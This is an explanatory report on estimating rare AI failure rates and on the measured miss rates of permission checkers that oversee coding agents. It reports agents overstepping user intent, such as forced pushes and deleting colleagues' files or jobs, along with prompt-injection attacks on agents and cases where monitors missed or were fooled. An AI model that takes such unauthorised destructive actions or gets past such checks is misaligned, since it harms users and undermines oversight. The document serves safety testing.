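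Weights are never negative, so an unbiased estimate can exceed ten times the true rate at most 10% of the time. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one doesn't give the upper bound a tester needs to accept a system.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposal distributions by altering a model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They then blended each proposal with the original model to keep the importance weights stable. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

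Their results also show why a single answer per prompt is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Rewording a request could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues combined estimates for many rewordings, and the combined estimates from 30% of the queries were good predictors of the worst risks among the other 70%.

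In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a model to make an event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of one), because they could calculate the true probability from the model's next-token probabilities. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. But on the smaller of their two models, one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of about 16.

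When the penalty was too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few easy routes to the event and the estimates were far too low, as with proposal 2. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot reveal routes missing from that sample. A tester can build several proposals in different ways and compare the results. Disagreement means that at least one proposal has missed something, though proposals that agree may all have missed the same thing. Finding every route is probably harder for real failures than for tokens, because the training can directly raise a token's probability, whereas nobody has an equally direct signal for "deletes something important".

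The same samples can provide the overseer's miss rate, as long as the tester keeps the weights. Suppose the overseer reviews the 250 deletions from proposal 1 and approves 2 of the 200 direct ones and 20 of the 50 scripts. The unweighted miss rate is 22/250, or 8.8%. The weighted rate is

(2 × 0.00005 + 20 × 0.0008) / (200 × 0.00005 + 50 × 0.0008) = 32%

The weighted figure is correct for the real agent, because that agent usually deletes databases through scripts. A tester could make a similar error by measuring an overseer on the outputs of a deliberately unsafe model and ignoring the weights.

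### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

Splitting methods reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a score measures how close an output is to failure, and the levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise to the failure threshold, then

chance of failure = chance of reaching L₁ × chance of reaching L₂ from L₁ × …

Nine stages that each let through one sample in ten give a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the tester discards the samples below the level, copies the rest, and varies the copies. With 1,000 samples per stage, this takes thousands of samples instead of billions. However, errors also multiply across stages, so if each stage's estimate is 20% too low, the final figure is too low by a factor of about 7.5.

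Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a small language model choose a given next token. The true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, were known from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and estimated the rate as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead varied the language model's internal activations, which avoids searching through text but requires a statistical model of which activations are typical. Some estimates were far too low because the statistical model fitted the extremes badly.

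They also found that the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. Splitting did better than its closest rival on most measures that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. The rival, which tended to overestimate, did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. Underestimates are also much worse for someone deciding whether to accept an overseer, because they could put an unsafe system into use.

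Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to answers that a model is still writing. All the text comes from the original model, so there is no proposal to build:

1. Start a fixed number of answers, such as 100, each with a weight of 1/100.
2. After some words, sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure, judging by a score or the model's internal activations.
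3. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy answers at random within small groups and drop some from large ones, then divide each group's total weight equally among its places.
4. Continue writing, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the answers that count as failures.

If 2 of the 100 answers look threatening, their group has a total weight of 0.02. With two groups, the threatening group gets 50 places, each with a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of those 50 answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

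Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the answers. Poor grouping makes it less precise, and a failure that gives no early sign may still never appear in the sample. The tester can also redefine failure afterwards and rescore the same answers. With importance sampling, a proposal distribution built for the old definition might miss failures under the new one.

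When estimating how often an overseer misses harmful actions, the overseer's own suspicion is a bad guide to which answers to copy. The actions it misses are the ones it doesn't find suspicious, so the search would move away from them. A separate measure of harm would be a better guide.

### Estimating without a failing input

To estimate a failure rate without finding an input that fails, the Alignment Research Center treats the model and a catastrophe detector as one neural network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Center starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and uses it to work out an approximate description of the activations at each layer in turn. The description of the last layer gives the probability that the output is 1.

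In the Center's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when an action is extreme in 20 ways at once. If each has probability 1/100 and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for any sample to reveal. But if a hidden instruction in one input in a million triggered all 20 together, the true rate would be at least 10⁻⁶. A useful method would have to find such common causes inside the network.

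In 2024 the Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a more recent, related method that did better than ordinary random sampling, including on rare events. It was tested on networks with random weights and simple, mathematically defined inputs, so the results don't show that it works on a trained language model. The Center also doesn't know how to build the catastrophe detector that its plan depends on.

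### The floor set by the judge

Every estimate of harmful behaviour depends on a judge, usually another language model, to decide which outputs are harmful. When harm is very rare, most of the outputs the judge flags can be harmless.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000 and detects 90% of harmful ones. If the model produces one harmful output in a million, the judge flags about 101 outputs per million, and about 100 of those flags are wrong. Importance sampling and splitting estimate the flagged share, so more samples only bring the estimate closer to 101 per million, not to the true rate of 1 per million.

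A raw estimate below the judge's rate of wrong flags is therefore suspect. Either the judge is more accurate on these outputs than on the ones used to test it, or the sample missed some outputs that the judge would flag. The missed outputs may include real failures as well as wrong flags.

Angell and colleagues estimate that, for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the judge would flag 5 × 10⁻¹² of the answers, or one in 200 billion. For this estimate to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag harmless answers no more often than that. This may be possible if nearly all the answers are plain refusals, but no direct test could confirm it.

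The Rogan–Gladen formula would subtract the judge's false flags, but it is rarely practical at such low rates. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000, measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about 100 million correctly labeled harmless outputs.

Reading the flagged outputs takes much less work. Importance sampling might produce only a few hundred, and the tester should start with those that have the largest weights. A harmless run is much more likely under the real agent than a deletion, so its weight is much larger. In the database example, that weight would be about 2 for a proposal that behaves harmlessly half the time. One wrong flag on such a run would add 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

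Reviewing flagged outputs does not correct for harm the judge misses. If the judge detects half of harmful outputs, the true rate is twice the estimate. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model could also produce harm that the judge never recognises. The tester can look for such harm by having experts label some unflagged outputs from the proposal, where hidden harm may be more common than in ordinary traffic.

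Wrong flags also inflate an overseer's measured miss rate, as mislabelled actions do in any test where harm is rare. Experts therefore have to check the flagged outputs before the tester calculates a miss rate from them.

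## A worked case: permission checkers for coding agents

Permission checkers oversee coding agents by approving or blocking their actions. In 2026, their published miss rates ranged from under 1% to 93%. Many developers now rely on one by default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions. Anyone who depends on a checker needs to know which published rate applies to their own work.

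Anthropic released its first figures for auto mode on 25 March 2026. It released more in August, some of them from outside testers. Trębacz and colleagues reported on OpenAI's Auto-review in April. Two academic groups ran harder tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests.

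The table's 95% intervals use the exact method and treat cases as independent, with two exceptions. Ji and colleagues calculated one interval themselves, allowing for several actions coming from one request, and the row with no successful attacks gives upper bounds.

| Source, date | Slice | Sample | Source of labels | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Not stated | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3–0.5% |
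| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | 52 | Employees' refusals and later flags | 17% misses | 8–30% |
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Written to be harmful | 5.7% misses | 4.3–7.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Not stated | Users' approvals | 99.1% approved | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic overeager actions | Not stated | Written to be harmful | 9.7% misses | – |
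| Ji and colleagues, April | Ambiguous tasks, Claude Code | 142 unsafe actions | A model, partly checked by a person | 81% misses | 74–87% |
| Anthropic, August | Planted dangerous commands, auto mode | 1,053 | Planted | 11% misses | 9–13% |
| Anthropic, August | The same commands, paid testers | 1,053 | Planted | 86% misses | 84–88% |
| Anthropic, August | Outside testers' synthetic attacks | Not stated | Written to be harmful | 12% misses, then 7% | – |
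| Anthropic, August | Prompt injection, auto mode | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | Whether the attack succeeded | 0 successes | at most 0.4–4% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November | Ambiguous tasks, Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions | Benchmark's rules | 54% misses | 33–74% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November | Ambiguous tasks, Codex | 84 out-of-scope actions | Benchmark's rules | 93% misses | 85–97% |
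| Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November | Ambiguous tasks, Qwen Code | 35 out-of-scope actions | Benchmark's rules | 80% misses | 63–92% |

### Two stages and their operating points

Auto mode's classifier decides in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input, reasons about it, and either confirms the block or lets the action run. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then the two together.

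| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first one flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can never reduce misses. Per 10,000 harmless calls, it releases about 810 of the 850 that the first stage would have blocked. Among the 52 overeager actions, it released about five that the first stage had caught. (A miss rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 of the 52 actions, so the figure is probably an average over several runs.)

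Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the base rate of harmful actions and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage adds about one miss and removes about 810 false alarms, so it is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than about 780 false alarms. False alarms do little harm here, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. Auto mode stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a false alarm wastes one minute, the second stage breaks even when a miss does as much harm as losing 13 hours of work. Many unwanted edits do less harm than that, but a leaked credential could do far more.

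A checker can be stricter about some kinds of action than others. By August, Anthropic had put sending code or secrets to outside destinations among the actions its classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave auto mode.

### What 52 real cases can show

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about 9 misses, with a confidence interval of 8% to 30%. To narrow that to about 5 points either side, Anthropic would need roughly 220 cases. Such cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. They may also be rare. In Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 5, monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If overeager actions were about as rare, 10,000 real calls would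 contain about one.

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

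These misses would barely affect average accuracy. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and a checker flags 0.4% of harmless ones, it is 99.58% accurate if it misses 17% of harmful actions and 99.52% accurate if it misses 81%.

### Approval rates and synthetic cases

OpenAI's 99.1% figure is an approval rate, so it measures how rarely Auto-review blocks an action. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route in four of the denied cases, and the other three ended with a question to the user, compared with 720 questions under manual approval.

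The 99.1% was measured on requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% is a false-alarm rate if those users were right. Users often approve requests out of habit, so their decisions don't reliably identify dangerous actions. But nearly all real requests are harmless, so the false-alarm rate is probably about right. The same data can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because a rule that approved everything would score 100%.

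Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The results depend heavily on which kinds of cases they include. Auto-review missed 0.7% of prompt-injection cases when the set covered running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data, and 9.8% when it also covered destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that Auto-review allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Some of these "misses" may therefore be disagreements over labels.

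On another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review missed 3.9% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with a miss rate per action, because a session counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it. A checker that missed half of all harmful actions would still catch 97% of sessions containing five of them, if its misses were independent.

### Auto mode against habitual approval

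Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, while Anthropic's paid testers blocked 143. The testers' block rate fell as sessions went on, but auto mode's did not. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode would have allowed.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers who saw those blocked only 6, or 5%. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. This estimate is pessimistic, because people might pay more attention if they saw only the few commands that auto mode had allowed.

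The advantage of 800 to 6 is too large to be chance, but the reviewers were testers in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage a project of their own. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the overeager actions in the March set. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the interval of 9% to 13% is too narrow. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run.

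Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each on a 10-point scale. Serious harm (7 or more) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, the share of sessions flagged may differ between the modes. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, they would flag such harm in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also choose their mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

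### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

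Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the rate on the separate set also started at 12%, it fell to about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%, so most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The comparison is good evidence that the new version is better, but as Anthropic notes, it does not measure the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

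A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. If the 720 runs for each model were independent, the upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario had the same result, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the bound would be about 4%.

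The result is much better evidence about the agents than about the checker. With permission checks turned off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts. If that average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop.

The results for Codex are more informative about its safeguards because the agent was easier to fool. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. The safeguards in Auto-review mode, which include the sandbox, cut successful attacks by about 69%. But the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly after the test.

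A bound from 72 fixed scenarios also does not limit what an attacker can find by searching. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published these results, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people and automated searches have misled Auto-review too.

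### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. For each request, the benchmark lists the items the agent may change. Many forbidden items, such as a colleague's job with a similar name, closely resemble permitted ones.

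Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something. The table lists file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, separately from the actions that the classifier judged.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits without review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
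| **All** | **142** | **115 (81%)** | **111** | **22 (20%)** |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. It was stricter when mistakes would affect live systems, but no better at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. Misses fell from 88% of unsafe actions on test systems to 75% on live systems, while false alarms rose from 9% of safe actions to 35%. Overall, auto mode raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely from 38 to 42 of 128.

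Auto mode exempts edits inside the project because developers can usually undo them with version control. In AmPermBench, however, some project files represented the state of jobs, services and stored data. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) described the exemption as still in place. Codex has a comparable gap. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it runs actions without review when the sandbox permits them. A tester should count unreviewed actions as approvals, because the user suffers the same harm whether the checker misjudged an action or never received it.

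The 81% miss rate also reflects the mix of tasks. Deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the miss rate is 37 of 58, or 64%. Some of the labels may also be wrong. A language model assigned them, and a person who checked 50 agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels changes the miss rate by less than 1.5 points. But at the same 12% disagreement rate, about 30 of all the labels would be doubtful. Even if 30 of the misses were really safe actions, the miss rate would be 85 of 112, or 76%.

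### Rules the checker never received

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran AmPermBench on newer versions of three products. The products' agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and the checkers approved most of them. In 132 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership.

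Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and project (or, for branches, which protected branches) limited the task. They ran the same checkers on the same recorded actions, with and without that sentence.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
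| Claude Code | 16 of 24 (67%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 77 of 84 (92%) | 17 and 22 of 84 (20% and 26%, two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold alone could not achieve. The figures are still rough. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs on the original requests. For 2 misses in 24, the interval for the miss rate is 1% to 27%.

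A checker can reasonably be faulted for breaking a rule it never received, because the colleague's files are gone whether or not it knew the rule, and a cautious checker could have asked whose files the user meant. The rates of 54% to 93% estimate what happens when users leave such rules unstated in tasks like these, while the rates of 8% to 26% measure how well the checkers apply rules they have been given.

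Stronger models didn't solve the problem of missing rules. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

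Counting failed reviews as correct blocks can make a poor checker look perfect. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests. One reviewer let no forbidden request through, but in 58 of those 80 cases it had failed to give a usable answer, and it allowed only 10 of the permitted requests. After the researchers constrained its output format, it still stopped every forbidden request and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. Testers should therefore record refusals and unreadable answers separately from denials.

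Checkers may also need more information to apply a rule. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier command. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read such outputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested nine models with a common checking procedure and found that stating the rules reduced misses from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs as well reduced them to 2%. With the outputs but not the rules, misses were slightly higher than with neither, at 62%.

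Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its classifier because they are the main route for injected instructions. It also found that including both tool outputs and the agent's own messages worsened results on its overeager cases. Anthropic didn't test outputs separately from messages or add missing rules, so this result doesn't conflict with the later finding. Including outputs helps the classifier identify targets but also exposes it more to attack, and a developer has to weigh the two.

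Some of the remaining misses come from how the checker weighs severity. In the second Codex run with rules stated, it correctly classified 76 of the 84 actions as probably unauthorised by the user. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scope. The benchmark counts every out-of-scope action as a miss if it is approved, but OpenAI designed Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm.

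### How one checker can have several miss rates

The same version of auto mode could miss 17% of one set and 81% of another. Suppose, with invented rates, that a checker misses 10% of harmful actions when the request makes the limits clear and 80% when it doesn't. If a tenth of the cases in a test are unclear, it misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If all of them are unclear, it misses 80%. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between their figure and Anthropic's to the workload and do not treat it as a contradiction.

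The other figures differ for similar reasons. The 11% is for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, the 7% is for attacks written to find weaknesses, and the successful-attack rate combines the agent's resistance with the checker's. The models and product versions also changed between March and November, so the rates don't form a trend.

### Decisions the figures can support

For someone who would otherwise run an agent with no checks, the March figures are probably enough. Even at 30%, the top of the interval for overeager actions, auto mode would stop most of the harmful actions that would otherwise go through. Unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6 also suggest that safeguards help. They most commonly happened in sessions with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux reproduced in Willison (2026). The statement doesn't give the number of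 sessions of each kind, however, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

The tester study supports switching to auto mode for people who approve prompts out of habit, but not for people who read each command carefully, because nobody has published a comparison with careful review. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for careful readers. Auto mode has since become the default, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

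A team whose agents can reach colleagues' files and jobs should give most weight to the ambiguous tasks. The most useful response may be to write the limits into requests or standing instructions, which helps both the agent and the checker. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. For each agent, that result puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the rate of such actions in similar tasks. The share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. The researchers wrote the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, so an ordinary user's instructions, which may be incomplete or wrong, would probably help less.

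The miss rates of 54%, 93% and 80% are a poor basis for choosing between products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. A buyer cares about how much harm the agent does with its checker in place. On the original requests, 13 of 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code. These counts allow a fairer comparison, though only for four kinds of clean-up task and one run of each.

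None of the figures are enough to justify letting a checker approve irreversible actions on a live system under a strict limit, such as a 1% miss rate. The largest set of real harmful actions has 52 cases, and Anthropic doesn't report how many were irreversible. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent cases of harmful, irreversible actions on live systems, with no misses.

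## Writing the acceptance rule

A developer who wants an overseer to approve irreversible actions should decide what test result would be good enough before running the test, and record it as an acceptance rule. The rule specifies an error measure, a limit on that error, and how strong the evidence must be that the overseer meets the limit. The right limit depends on the deployment, so the limits below are only examples.

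### Forms of the rule

Overseers A and B, from the first section, judged 10,000 actions, of which 90 were reversible harms and 10 were irreversible harms. A missed 5 reversible harms and 8 irreversible ones, and raised 20 false alarms. B missed 9 reversible harms and 1 irreversible one, and raised 150 false alarms.

The simplest rule is a floor on average accuracy. With n cases,

1 − (number of errors / n) ≥ F

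If F is 98%, both overseers pass, and so does a rule that approves everything.

A ceiling on severity-weighted error gives each mistake a weight for the harm it does:

(sum of the weights of all errors) / n ≤ C

Suppose a false alarm has a weight of 1, a missed reversible harm 20, and a missed irreversible harm 1,000, far above the crossover at 30. A then averages 0.81 units per action and B averages 0.13, so only B meets a ceiling of 0.2. But 1,000 of B's 1,330 units come from one missed irreversible harm. A second would have raised B's average to 0.23, above the ceiling.

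A ceiling on the worst slice limits the highest error rate in any slice:

maximum over slices of (errors in the slice / cases in the slice) ≤ L

If the slices are acceptable actions, reversible harms and irreversible harms, A's worst error rate is 80% and B's is 10%. Blocking everything also fails, because it gets every acceptable action wrong.

Machine learning researchers call this measure worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appeared against water. It was right on 97.3% of test pictures but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Training for the worst group instead, with a strong penalty against overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% and lowered average accuracy to 96.6%. The first model had scored at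 least 99.9% on its worst group of training pictures, so testing it on those pictures would not have revealed the problem.

Sagawa and colleagues also point out that the worst group's error rate is the highest average error any mix of the groups can produce. A ceiling on the worst slice's error rate therefore also limits average error when traffic shifts between slices, as long as the error rate within each slice stays the same. If the rule only sets a floor on average accuracy, the same shift can push the system below it.

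Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, does not need slices. It is the mean loss over the worst share α of cases:

(sum of the αn largest losses) / (αn) ≤ V

The result depends on how the tester scores a loss. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proved that if every error counts as 1 and every correct verdict as 0, the measure equals the average error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 1%, A scores 33% and B scores 100%. Under this scoring, the measure can never favour an overseer with a lower average accuracy, so it gives the tester no information beyond the average.

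With the severity weights, the worst 100 cases average 81.2 units for A and 12.7 for B. However, blocking everything scores only 1.0, because each false alarm has a weight of 1 and the measure excludes any beyond the worst 100. The measure therefore needs a separate ceiling on false alarms.

The proof by Zhai and colleagues covers models that always give the same verdict on the same case. Choosing between judges at random can improve the score without lowering the average error rate. Suppose five judges are each right 90% of the time and no more than one is wrong on any case. With α = 10%, each judge alone scores 100%. Picking one of the five at random for each case scores 20%, although the average error rate is still 10%. This could make a permission checker less reliable, because if an agent can resubmit an action, half of all cases might eventually get a wrong verdict, instead of a tenth.

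A combined rule sets a floor for the average and a separate ceiling for each named slice:

average accuracy ≥ F, and error rate in slice g ≤ L(g) for every named slice g

Separate ceilings matter because a 20% limit might be tolerable for some misses but would be far too lenient for false alarms. The table uses a floor of 98% and ceilings of 2% on false alarms and 20% on each kind of miss.

| Rule and example limit | A | B | Approve everything | Block everything |
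|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, at least 98% | 99.67%, pass | 98.40%, pass | 99.00%, pass | 1.00%, fail |
| Severity-weighted error, at most 0.2 | 0.81, fail | 0.13, pass | 1.18, fail | 0.99, fail |
| Worst slice, at most 20% | 80%, fail | 10%, pass | 100%, fail | 100%, fail |
| Worst 1% of cases, right or wrong, at most 50% | 33%, pass | 100%, fail | 100%, fail | 100%, fail |
| Worst 1% of cases, by severity, at most 20 | 81.2, fail | 12.7, pass | 118, fail | 1.0, pass |
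| Combined rule | fail | pass | fail | fail |

### Choosing the worst share

Conditional value at risk can also apply to groups of cases. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use it to find the highest average loss in any subgroup that is defined by stated properties and makes up at least a share α of the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) warns that the single-loss and group versions measure different risks, so a report should state which one it uses.

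The choice of α can reverse a comparison. If the three slices define the parts, the highest error rates for A and B are:

| Smallest share considered (α) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% |
| 1% | 13% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

When α is 5%, the worst part of the traffic contains all 100 harmful actions and 400 acceptable ones, so A's low false-alarm rate outweighs its misses. Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group that needs protection. For data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. By that rule, α would have to be 0.1% here to protect against irreversible harms.

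A tester can instead fix the highest acceptable error rate and report the smallest α that meets it. For A and a limit of 20%, that α is 0.52%, about five times the size of the irreversible slice. The method can reveal combinations of properties that nobody named, but it has to predict error rates from those properties and still needs enough labelled cases of any rare combination. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to work at different values of α but offers no rule for choosing one for a particular deployment.

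Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply such a rule to language models. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three model judges score the harm in each answer, and proposed admitting a model only if its mean score over the worst 5% of prompts stays within a set tolerance. Using this tail measure instead of the ordinary mean made little difference in their results. The same five models would meet a tolerance of 4 on the tail measure and a ceiling of 0.6 on the mean, and the two measures rank all 11 models identically except for one neighbouring pair. They also caution that a model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer, much as blocking everything does well in the table of rules.

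### What the sample has to show

So far we have treated the 10,000 actions as the full traffic, but usually they are a sample, and the rule has to hold for the traffic they came from. B missed 1 of 10 irreversible harms, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate, by the exact method, is about 39%, and B fails a 20% ceiling. If B missed 10 of 100, the bound would be about 16%, and B would pass.

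A test can therefore end in a pass, a failure or no decision. An overseer passes a slice if the upper bound is below the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. A fails, because 8 misses in 10 give a lower bound of 49%. B gets no decision, because 1 miss in 10 gives bounds of 0.5% and 39%. B should not approve irreversible actions until the tester has collected more cases. Finding 100 irreversible harms in random traffic would take about 100,000 labels, so the tester may have to use past incidents or write cases.

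Extending the sample from 10 cases to 100 does not weaken the final bound here, because B could not have passed on the first 10. Even a perfect score on 10 cases gives an upper bound of 26%, which is above the 20% ceiling. An overseer needs at least 14 cases to pass, and many more to have a fair chance of passing. With 100 cases, the rule allows 13 misses, and an overseer whose true miss rate is 10% passes 88% of the time.

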